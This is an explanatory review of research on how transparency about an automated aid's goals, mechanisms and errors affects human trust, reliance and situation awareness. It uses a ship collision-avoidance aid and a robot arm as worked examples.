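# Transparency about an AI system's goals, mechanisms and errors, and its effects on understanding and trust

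## What are transparency, trust and situation awareness in human-AI interaction?

In research on how people work with automated systems, transparency is the degree to which a system's interface or instructions let a person understand its aims, how it works and how well it is likely to perform. This research is part of human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies the fit between people and machines. Researchers studied autopilots, alarms and the controllers of industrial plants long before image classifiers and chatbots, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

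A system can be transparent about its goals, its mechanisms and its errors. Goal information covers its purpose, current goal, intentions and plan. Mechanism information covers the variables it uses to decide, their weights, and the reasons for a given output. Error information covers how likely it is to be wrong, either across many cases (the overall error rate) or in the current one (case confidence). For example, a car's navigation system could show the driver its planned route, explain that it picks routes by travel time and ignores tolls, and give the usual error in its arrival times. Each kind of information may help the driver in a different way, and having all three may not improve their driving.

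Much of the evidence comes from experiments with decision aids, which are systems that recommend an answer or action that a person may accept or reject. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had undergraduates steer a simulated ship that was about to collide with another. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right, and the student then had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. Caskade recommended the wrong direction on 4 of the 32 trials that called for a turn. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong, and nothing on the screen marked the wrong recommendations.

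Definitions of transparency vary. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define it as how well an interface supports an operator's comprehension of an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Pharmer and colleagues define it by its purpose, as information that lets operators form a suitable mental model and level of trust. The interface definition is safer for interpreting experiments because it leaves open whether the information helps.

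### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most later authors adopt this definition. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Many human-factors papers call this behaviour "dependence", and reserve "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for taking no action while the alarm is silent.

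Trust alone does not determine whether people use a system, because it is only one step in the process that leads to behaviour. Lee and See take from social psychology a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or decide that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Another may distrust it but use it because both hands are full. A third may trust the autopilot but trust their own skill more.

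Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust.

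The corresponding behavioural errors are overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. Both have caused harm outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

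Increasing trust therefore cannot be the aim of transparency. If a display shows that an aid has no sensor data for the terrain ahead, a user who understands the display should trust the aid less there, but a designer who measured success by trust ratings would record a failure. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, and they want it to be low where a system is unreliable.

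### Situation awareness and mental models

Unlike trust, which concerns what a person feels about the system, situation awareness concerns what the person knows about the state of things at a given moment. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley developed the idea with pilots in mind, and Endsley (1995) set out the full theory. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a changing situation, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

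The ship task illustrates the three levels, each of which builds on the one before. At the level of perception, the navigator notices another vessel off to the right and its heading and speed. Comprehension means understanding that the two courses cross, that the collision regulations require her ship to give way, and that she should do so by passing behind the other vessel. Projection means judging how close the ships will come if she holds her course and how close if she turns, given that a ship responds slowly to the helm. She can fail at any level. She might never notice the vessel, or notice it but wrongly assume that it will give way, or understand the situation perfectly but start her turn too late.

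Researchers measure situation awareness with probe questions. In the best-known procedure, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask the participant about the situation. They then score the answers against the simulator's record. Our navigator might have to mark the other ship's position (perception), state which vessel must give way (comprehension) and estimate the distance at the closest point if nobody turns (projection). In another method, researchers leave the screens on and time the answers while the work continues, so participants also get credit for knowing where to find information. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness, but someone who has missed a ship won't know to lower their rating.

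When a ship's bridge has an AI aid, the crew must be aware of the aid as well as the sea. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) separates awareness of the task, of the AI agent and of the teamwork between person and agent. The distinction matters when interpreting results, because if the probes cover only what the agent is doing, and the display shows this, a higher score may mean little more than that participants read the display. They may not have understood the traffic any better.

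Situation awareness seems to matter for performance. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This count includes only favourable studies, so it does not show how strong the relation is or how many studies found none. A person can also understand a situation fully and still make a poor choice.

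A mental model is a person's general understanding of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. It lasts longer than situation awareness. The navigator's picture of the traffic changes from second to second, but her belief that the aid weighs safety against delay may last for months. According to the National Academies committee, real-time displays support situation awareness, while explanations of past decisions mostly improve the mental model, because an operator under time pressure cannot absorb an explanation in the moment. The committee also expects mental models to go out of date more often as systems learn and change. Chen and colleagues based their SAT model, which describes what an agent should disclose, on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

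### What can happen to a piece of advice

To judge how well a user relies on an aid, researchers need to count the user's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Chen and colleagues classify these outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell one kind of event from another.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit | Miss (underreliance) |
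| Advice is wrong | False alarm (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of right advice that the user accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. Chen and colleagues allow for one more outcome, in which the user rejects wrong advice but then gives a wrong answer of their own. This cannot happen when there are only two possible answers, as in the calculations below.

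Their version of the table also has a column for trust, which labels accepting wrong advice "overtrust" and accepting right advice "calibrated trust". This seems to measure an attitude by a single act. A user who accepts all advice without checking it would count as having calibrated trust whenever the advice happened to be right.

Two further quantities summarise the table. Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong advice accepted, and let z convert a proportion into its position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle (z of 0.50 is 0, z of 0.80 is about 0.84). Then

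d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong. When d′ is zero, the user accepts both equally often. Agreement bias, c, measures how inclined the user is to agree with advice whether or not it is right, and a negative value means the user leans towards accepting it.

An invented example shows why all these numbers are needed. An aid is right on 75 of 100 cases. Two comparable users work through the cases. One sees only the aid's recommendations, and the other also sees some information about the aid.

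| Invented example | Bare recommendations | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | 10 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 79 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| Agreement bias, c | −0.55 | −0.83 |

With the information, the user makes nine more correct decisions, all because they reject fewer right answers. They still accept fifteen wrong answers, as many as before, and have become more inclined to agree with the system. Sensitivity nearly doubles, so a summary could fairly call the information a success without showing that the user catches no more errors. That might be acceptable for loan applications, but if the system were checking scans for tumours and its wrong answers were all-clears, the patients whose tumours it missed would be no better off.

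Correct decisions can increase without any improvement in judgement. Suppose the information had only made the user more willing to accept answers, leaving d′ at 0.59. A user who accepted 69 of the right answers would then also accept about 20 of the 25 wrong ones, and the number of correct decisions would still rise from 70 to 74.

The user in the left-hand column accepts 75 of 100 recommendations (60 right and 15 wrong), which matches the aid's accuracy exactly. Researchers call this probability matching, and it looks like perfect calibration. But knowing how often an aid is right does not help much in identifying which recommendations are right. This user makes 70 correct decisions, five fewer than someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it.

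The four-way count also cannot distinguish a user who accepts right advice after judging it sound from one who reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this problem and found that 20 used a two-step procedure, in which participants answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. This permits two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. The procedure loses some realism, since few people at work write down an answer before they look at the machine's. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, many of them crowd workers with no stake in the task.

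Real results can resemble the invented ones. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave 131 people mock AI advice on classifying images. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Participants accepted 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. Under the formulas above, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.5, which means that participants could tell right advice from wrong but clearly leaned towards agreeing with the AI.

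Peters and Scharlau also told half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice. This made almost no difference to how much wrong advice people accepted (44.2% against 46.0%), though it should have helped if overreliance came simply from too much trust. The warned group also benefited slightly less from correct advice. A general appeal for less trust therefore does not seem to be the remedy either, at least when given only once, at the start.

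### Trust ratings and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites a review that found more than 30 measures of trust in automation, including counts of how often people use the system. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, concluded that trust scales measure more than one construct. Researchers can use behaviour to measure trust, or trust to predict behaviour, only if the two are correlated.

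*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured both people's reported trust in an automated system and their dependence on it. It found no significant correlation between the two across individuals. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, more reliable automation increased both trust and dependence, but the effect on trust was more than twice as large.

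An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, found an average correlation of about .15 between trust and dependence, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −.23 to .71, with the highest coming from an experiment with six people. Trust was somewhat more strongly related to where people looked. In the eye-tracking studies, people who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of −.31.

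Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the link between trust and dependence is so weak because the same condition can push them in opposite directions. When a task gets harder, the aid makes more visible errors, which lowers trust, but the person also struggles more and may depend on the aid more. Noisy questionnaires probably also weaken the measured link, since they correlate weakly with anything.

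Later evidence on whether trust predicts reliance is mixed. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US military aviators work through a multitasking simulation with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it, though 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate relation. *Interacting with fallible AI*, by contrast, found that people who reported more trust accepted more advice, with a correlation of .37. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, also found that trust predicted reliance, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in reliance.

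When trust predicts reliance, as it sometimes does, more trusting people agree more with the advice, whether it is right or wrong. In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants with more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice. The more trusting dermatologists were likewise readier to switch to a correct recommendation and less likely to resist an incorrect one. A display that raises trust ratings might therefore make users better at using the aid or only more willing to agree with it, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

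## How can transparency about goals, mechanisms and errors be told apart?

A ship's collision-avoidance aid recommends that the navigator turn right. It could also display what the turn is for, how it selected that direction, or how likely the recommendation is to be wrong.

Caskade, the aid in the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, is simple enough to show how the three kinds of transparency differ. For each direction of turn, it calculates three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for coming close to the other ship, straying from the original course, and breaking the collision regulations. It adds them with equal weight and recommends the direction with the smaller total.

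Suppose a right turn gets penalties of 0.6 for closeness, 0.5 for straying and 0 for the regulations, for a total of 1.1. A left turn gets 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, for a total of 1.6. These penalties are invented, as are the plan and the confidence figure in the table below, but the scoring method and the overall error rate are Caskade's.

| Kind of information | What the navigator might learn about "turn right" |
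|---|---|
| Goal | The turn will take the ship behind the other vessel. After that, the aid plans a return to the original course. |
| Mechanism | Right scored 1.1 and left 1.6. A left turn would leave more room and mean a shorter detour, but it would go against the regulations. |
| Error (overall error rate) | The aid recommends the wrong direction about one time in eight. |
| Error (case confidence) | The aid puts the chance that right is correct this time at 70%. |

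With only the goal information, the navigator knows where the ship is going next and can object if there are shallows on that side, but she doesn't know that the aid passed over a turn with more room. She would learn that from the mechanism information. If the other captain had just agreed by radio to let her pass in front, she could then set aside the penalty for the regulations and turn left. But she can't tell from the scores whether the turn is a short detour or the start of a new route. A navigator who had only read the shipping company's records might know that one recommendation in eight is wrong but not what the aid takes into account.

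This kind of partial knowledge is common in experiments. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told the students the three factors in the score but not the formula. The students didn't know the error rate either, so they had some information about the mechanism and almost none about errors.

A user can have one kind of information without the others, but she may then misread it. An error rate, for example, depends on what counts as an error. Pharmer and colleagues counted advice as wrong when it was the opposite of the best manoeuvre, judged by safety, efficiency and the regulations together. A navigator who didn't know the aid's goal and believed that it simply looked for the widest gap would take "wrong one time in eight" to mean that it missed the widest gap one time in eight.

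The line between goals and mechanisms is also less sharp than it looks in the table, because keeping the ships apart is both one of the aid's goals and a term in its formula. One test is whether a statement would still be true if engineers replaced the decision procedure with another that served the same end. "The aid tries to keep the ships apart without a long detour" would still be true if they swapped the formula for a neural network trained on captains' choices. "The aid gives distance and detour equal weight" would not, so it is information about the mechanism.

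Researchers have often used the word "transparency" to cover goals, mechanisms and errors alike. Bhaskara's (2017) review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, found that earlier authors had used it to mean understanding why a system behaved as it did, how reliable it is, how prone it is to errors, or what it intends to do. A finding that "transparency" helps users may therefore concern any of these.

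### Purpose, process and performance

The best-known way of separating these three kinds of transparency began as a theory of trust. Lee and See argue that people base their trust in automation on its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why designers developed the system and whether people use it as intended. Process is how the system operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliable it is. Lee and See found much the same division in research on trust between people, where the corresponding qualities are benevolence, integrity and ability.

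The three bases correspond roughly to goal, mechanism and error information. The match is weakest for purpose, because a designer's intent doesn't change from one moment to the next. A navigator who knows that Caskade was designed for two ships in open water can work out that she shouldn't use it in a crowded harbour, but she still can't tell what the current turn is for. Chen and colleagues changed this part of the scheme when they adopted it ten years later. Their example of purpose is what an unmanned vehicle is currently doing, such as looking for threats along a route. Performance is broader than error information, since it includes everything the system can do.

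Lee and See also describe how people draw inferences from one basis of trust to another. Someone who watches a system perform well may infer that its algorithms are sound, and someone who understands the algorithms may estimate how well the system will perform. Trust falls if what the person later sees contradicts these inferences.

Users may infer one kind of information from another, which complicates any experiment that gives them one kind and measures trust. A navigator who learns that a decision aid takes account of the collision regulations may conclude that it is usually right, though nobody has told her so. If her trust rises, the cause may be her guess about errors, which may be wrong.

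### What a robot should convey

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013), a psychologist at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, shifted the focus from what trust is based on to what is communicated. He lists four "models" that a robot should help its user form, each a body of knowledge about one aspect of the robot.

The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the broad principles for how it interacts with people, including whether it could ever override a human order. The task model covers what it is doing now. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who thinks it is flying home will suspect a fault, while one who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone. The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions. An operator who knows it combines satellite images with data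 from ground sensors can take over the steering if someone has tampered with the sensors. The environment model covers the robot's information about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

The analytical model consists almost entirely of information about mechanisms. Goals are split between the intentional and task models, and Lyons also puts errors in the task model. For instance, a rescue robot should warn its operator that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains.

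This grouping is useful for planning when to convey each kind of information. Current goals and current reliability both change during a mission, so they belong on the screen, whereas Lyons suggests that training can teach the robot's purpose and decision logic beforehand. The grouping is awkward for experiments, because if operators did better with a display of the whole task model, researchers couldn't tell whether the goal or the warning about reliability had helped.

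Lyons adds two models for information about the person. One covers who is responsible for which task, and the other covers the robot's estimate of how tired, stressed or overloaded its operator is. Neither is about the system's goals, mechanisms or errors, although a driver would surely want to know that his car had taken over because it classed him as drowsy.

Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, sort the same models into shared intent and shared awareness. They include social signals under shared intent, and suggest that a robot might tell its user that a recommendation is in her best interests, given its assessment of her goals. This contains no goal information in the sense used here, because the navigator would not learn what the aid takes her goals to be or what the manoeuvre should achieve. She might well trust the aid more, though.

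### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness, divides what an operator learns about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

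For the ship, level 1 might be "turn right to pass behind the other vessel", level 2 "a left turn would go against the regulations", and level 3 "closest approach 600 metres, give or take 150".

This framework comes closest to separating goal, mechanism and error information. In practice, however, levels 1 and 2 have not been clearly separated. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The mule's level 1 display included the strongest current influence on its reasoning, which is mechanism information.

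In an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), students chose between unmanned vehicles with the help of an aid. The low-transparency display, which roughly corresponded to level 1, also included some mechanism information, because it showed how much weight the aid gave each of the vehicles' capabilities. In both cases, comparing level 1 with the higher levels partly means comparing some mechanism information with more of it.

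The 2018 paper also extends the model so that information flows both ways. It argues that an agent working as a teammate needs to know the person's goals, reasoning and expectations. Suppose an agent reports that its plan respects three constraints. An operator with newer information may know that one of them no longer matters, and can tell the agent to ignore it. The agent then replans, which changes both its reasons and its predictions. If events later contradict the predictions, it has to replan again.

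Transparency as defined here concerns what the user learns, so it doesn't include what the navigator tells the aid. But the extension does provide a reason, unrelated to trust, to give people information about mechanisms, since they can correct only the assumptions they can see.

### Other ways to divide the information

Endsley's later work divides information mainly by time. *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a summary of a talk, describes transparent displays as current and forward-looking, and explanations as mostly retrospective. Information with the same content can fall on either side of this division. "A left turn would go against the regulations" is mechanism information whether the navigator reads it during the manoeuvre or in port the next day, though the timing may decide whether she can use it. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* separates awareness of the task, the agent and the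 teamwork. This doesn't distinguish the three kinds of information either, since a user's awareness of the agent could include its goals, its reasoning and its errors.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) starts from what the user needs to know. It also has three levels modelled on Endsley's. Level 1 covers what a system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for a different result. Sanneman and Shah designed the framework for image classifiers and other systems that make no plans, as well as for robots and agents.

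Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 1. Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2 because a goal can explain an action. In ordinary speech, people can answer "Why did you turn right?" with a goal ("to pass behind her") or a mechanism ("because the left turn scored worse"). A display described as giving reasons might therefore contain only goals. The replaced-procedure test still separates the two answers, since only the second would become false if the aid worked differently.

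Mechanism information falls under all three of Sanneman and Shah's levels. The variables are inputs, so they belong to level 1, the reasons belong to level 2, and statements such as "the aid would have recommended left if the other ship had been slower" belong to level 3. None of the three definitions covers how likely the system is to be wrong, even though Sanneman and Shah adopt a definition of explainable AI that includes describing a system's strengths and weaknesses.

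*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents another scheme, in displays designed for someone supervising an autonomous ship from shore. Its three layers follow the steps by which the system processes information, in reverse order. The first layer shows the decision. In the paper's example, this includes a 12-degree turn to starboard (right), the track planned for the next eighteen minutes, and a label indicating that the ship will give way. The second layer adds the analysis, marking the vessel on a collision course in red and showing where the ship has room to manoeuvre. The third adds the input data, such as the type of every vessel nearby and the status of the sensors.

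They reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and will look into its reasoning only afterwards. As they describe it, even their fullest display gives no estimate of how often the system is wrong or how confident it is in the turn.

| Framework | Goal information | Mechanism information | Error information | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
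| Lee and See | Purpose | Process | Performance | Purpose is the designer's intent and leaves out the current plan. Performance includes ability as well as errors. |
| Lyons | Intentional model, part of task model | Analytical model | Part of task model | The task model mixes current goals with errors. The environment model and the two about the person have no clear place. |
| Chen and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2 | Part of level 3 | Level 3 also holds projected outcomes. |
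| Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues | Goals and actions | Reasoning | Part of projections | What the person tells the agent has no place. |
| Endsley | Current or retrospective | Current or retrospective | Current or retrospective | The division is by time and not by content. |
| Sanneman and Shah | Plans at level 1, goals at level 2 | Parts of all three levels | Not in the definitions | Goals and reasons share a level. |
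| van de Merwe and colleagues | Decision layer | Analysis and input layers | Sensor status only | The display has neither an error rate nor a confidence figure. |

The frameworks agree most about mechanism information and least about errors. Nearly all of them recognise mechanism information as distinct, however they divide it among their categories.

### Do the levels build on each other?

Endsley's higher levels depend on the lower ones. For example, a navigator can't predict the path of a ship that she hasn't noticed. Chen and colleagues borrowed the levels without this dependence. They regard theirs as different aspects of transparency, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later called their levels independent.

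Both positions can be right, because Endsley was describing what a person knows and Chen and colleagues were describing what an interface provides. A designer can easily leave the reasoning off the screen, but whether the navigator needs it depends on what she already knows. If she is experienced and reads "turn right, closest approach 600 metres", she can probably work out the reason from the regulations, whereas a novice has to take the advice on trust.

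Even on the screen, some items can't be understood without others. "Closest approach 600 metres", "70% confident" and the reason behind a recommendation are useless unless the navigator knows which manoeuvre the aid is proposing. The navigator can use them without knowing the goal or the plan beyond the next turn, though both are at level 1, like the proposed action. The scoring formula and the overall error rate describe the aid in general, so the navigator can understand them without a recommendation and could learn them ashore.

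It is therefore plausible that the levels are independent, except for the proposed action, but the main experiments on the model did not test this. In the study of the robotic mule, and in two studies of an agent that planned routes for unmanned vehicles, every display with level 3 information also had levels 1 and 2, so none tested the combination of levels 1 and 3 alone that Chen and colleagues proposed for urgent decisions. In the mule study, participants understood the mule's reasoning better when the display included its predictions than when it gave the reasoning without them. This suggests that a level of display can affect more than the matching level of awareness.

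Calling these kinds of information "levels" is misleading because it suggests a single scale from less transparency to more, when they need not build on each other. Experimenters reinforce that impression when they name their conditions "low" and "high" transparency. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the high-transparency display added both the aid's calculations and the projected effects of things like rain. If users do better with such a display, they may have benefited from either addition alone or only from having both.

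### Where does error information belong?

Chen and colleagues put the likelihood of failure at level 3, along with the predicted consequences of an action. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but treat an aid's confidence as separate from transparency. They argue that confidence concerns the aid's statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into how the aid works. They add that people misjudge probabilities in well-known ways, and that a designer can attach a confidence label to any display, whatever else it shows.

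Pharmer and colleagues, by contrast, count confidence ratings as a form of transparency. Neither team found that confidence information improved people's use of the aid overall. Pharmer and colleagues treated this as a failure of one form of transparency, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues could report that transparency helped and confidence information did not. Because of this difference in definition, their main conclusions can seem to conflict even though their findings on confidence agree.

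Level 3 in fact covers several quantities that can move separately. Take four statements about the ship:

- The other vessel may be doing anything from 10 to 14 knots (uncertainty about the environment).
- A right turn will take the ship past it at 600 metres (projected outcome).
- The chance that right is the correct direction is 70% (case confidence).
- The aid recommends the wrong direction one time in eight (overall error rate).

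Uncertainty about the environment need not lower case confidence. If a right turn is the better choice at every speed from 10 to 14 knots, confidence in that advice can be almost complete even when the exact speed within that range is unknown. Conversely, confidence can be low even when the position and speed of both ships are known exactly, because the two directions score nearly the same and a small error in the calculation would reverse their order. Tatasciore and colleagues make a related point about a warning that fog may affect a vehicle's speed. The warning casts doubt on one of the aid's inputs, but the user still has to work out how much that matters for the recommendation.

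An aid can have high confidence in its advice and still predict a bad outcome. For example, the other ship may already be so close that a right turn has only an even chance of avoiding a collision, while a left turn is almost certain to cause one. An aid that had calculated this should give nearly 100% confidence that right is the correct direction, and also predict a 50% chance of collision. The SAT model's phrase "likelihood of success or failure" could refer to either number. A navigator who read "50%" as doubt about the advice might hesitate or turn left when she should turn right at once.

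The ambiguity has carried over into experiments. Several researchers have separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3 and tested the effect of adding it, but they mostly added uncertainty about the environment. The mule study used halos around the icons for things the robot had detected, and the studies of the planning agent included warnings like the one about fog. Results from these displays can't be pooled with results for statements like "70% confident", because a user has to work out much more from a halo before she can decide whether to accept a recommendation.

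The engineers Endsley and Jones make finer distinctions, which the National Academies committee adopts. They separate uncertainty in the data (for example, a ship's noisy radar signal), in the system's interpretation of the data (whether the echo is a tanker or a fishing boat), in its projections (where that vessel will be in ten minutes), and in the decision (the turn). But they define uncertainty in the decision as the likelihood that the chosen action will bring the desired result. In the near-collision above, that would be 50%, and they would have no term for the aid's near-certainty about the direction. The committee lists the system's history and general reliability separately.

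Error information is best treated as a distinct kind of transparency. It counts as transparency because it helps a person understand how well a system is likely to perform, but Tatasciore and colleagues are right that it differs from an account of how the system works. Their distinction goes too far only if it leads readers to think that a system could be fully transparent when its error rate is hidden.

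Taking error information out of level 3 makes it unclear which category projected outcomes belong to, which is a weakness of the three-way distinction. Their category depends on their role. Caskade compares the predicted distances for the two turns to choose between them, so a predicted distance is one of its variables and counts as mechanism information. The track that van de Merwe and colleagues draw on the radar screen describes the ship's plan, so it counts as goal information. Neither shows the user how likely the system is to be wrong.

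Case confidence and the overall error rate are both error information, and arithmetic connects them. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the aid was "highly confident" in half of its recommendations and right in 90% of those. It was "somewhat confident" in the other half and right in 60%. Its overall accuracy was therefore

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75

and its overall error rate was 25%. The calculation doesn't work backwards. An aid that was right 75% of the time under both labels would have the same overall error rate, and its labels would be worthless. A user who knows only that the aid is wrong on a quarter of cases has the same reason to doubt every recommendation. With accurate labels, she can direct most of her checking to the half of the cases in which four recommendations in ten are wrong.

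The warning from Lyons's rescue robot that its sensors are less reliable in mountains falls between these two. It is more specific than an overall error rate because it covers one type of case, but it is the same for every mountain search, whether the robot finds the victim or misses them.

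## What do users gain from knowing what a system is trying to do?

When a driver asks what her navigation app is trying to do, she could mean four things. She may want to know what its designers built it for. If they built it for cars, it may ignore low bridges, which matters if she is driving a lorry. She may want to know its objective, the quantity it minimises or maximises. An app that minimises travel time will send her down a farm track if that saves a minute. Most often she wants to know its current goal and plan, such as the destination and the next few turns. She may also want to know whose interests it serves. If a city paid the app's owner to spread out traffic, some drivers would get slower routes for the benefit of everyone else.

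| Meaning of "intention" | Question it answers for the user | Element of trust it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose | Is it fit for my task? | Ability, for this task |
| Objective | What will it sacrifice, and for what? | Integrity |
| Current goal and plan | What will it do next? | Ability, through predictability |
| Interests served | Is it on my side? | Benevolence |

Lee and See match a machine's performance with human ability, its process with integrity, and its purpose with benevolence. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person deciding whether to trust accepts, and benevolence means having motives that match that person's. They count predictability as part of performance, so it comes under ability.

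Operators who know what a machine was designed for are expected to trust it to do that job. But a machine can do what its designers intended without serving its user's interests. For example, the fact that a slot machine works as intended gives the player no reason to think it will benefit her.

Trust may last longer when it rests on an understanding of motives. In the research on close relationships that Lee and See review, such trust was less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. An app has no motives, so the driver would have to understand its owner's, and it is uncertain whether the finding applies to apps. Stating a goal also carries a risk. Managers do particular damage to trust when their actions contradict their stated intentions, and a self-driving car might do the same if it drives past the exit on its displayed route.

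### How a system can convey its goals

Users can learn in training what a system was designed to do, but to know its current goal they need a live display, such as a route drawn on a map or an on-screen box around the object a robot arm is about to grasp. Level 1 of the SAT model consists mostly of such displays.

Robots that move among the public need other methods, because passers-by have no training and no screen. Designers have tried lights, spoken phrases, text on the robot's body and movement. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) distinguishes a signal's legibility (how correctly people interpret it) from its intuitiveness (how easy it seems to understand without instruction). For example, warehouse staff may correctly interpret a code of coloured lights they have learned, even if a visitor could not understand it without being taught.

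A robot can show its goal through movement without extra equipment, but an efficient movement can be ambiguous. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. If it goes straight to the right-hand cup, the first half of the movement looks much like a reach for the left-hand one. An observer can tell sooner which cup it will pick up if the arm swings out to the right first.

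Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call the straight reach predictable and the curved one legible. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The first inference goes from goal to movement, and the second from movement to goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion to the clear handwriting people make an effort to produce when someone else has to read it, and predictable motion to the usual scrawl their friends would expect in their diary.

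To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of how the observer infers its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects it to move efficiently. She therefore asks how much sense the movement so far would make for each possible goal G:

P(G | movement so far) ∝ exp[V_G(S) − V_G(Q)] × P(G)

Here S is where the hand started, Q is where it is now, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand. V_G(S) and V_G(Q) are the costs of the best paths to G from the start and from the current position, and their difference is the progress the hand has made towards G. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

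In an example with invented distances, cost is path length in units of 10 cm. Both cups start 5 units from the hand and are equally likely to be its target. The hand then moves 2 units.

| Path to the right-hand cup | Distance left to right-hand cup | Distance left to left-hand cup | Probability of right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (predictable) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 62% |
| Curved (legible) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 73% |

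For the straight path, the right-hand cup scores exp(5 − 3.0) = 7.4 and the left-hand cup scores exp(5 − 3.5) = 4.5, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 7.4 / (7.4 + 4.5) = 62%. The curved path lowers the scores to 5.0 and 1.8 because it is a detour to either cup. But it is a much worse route to the left-hand cup, so the observer becomes more confident that the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. The curved path is at least 8% longer than the straight one.

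The percentages depend on the unit used for distance, which represents how strictly the observer expects an efficient path. If the same distances were given in centimetres, even the straight path would give 99%. Researchers therefore have to find out from real people how much a detour helps.

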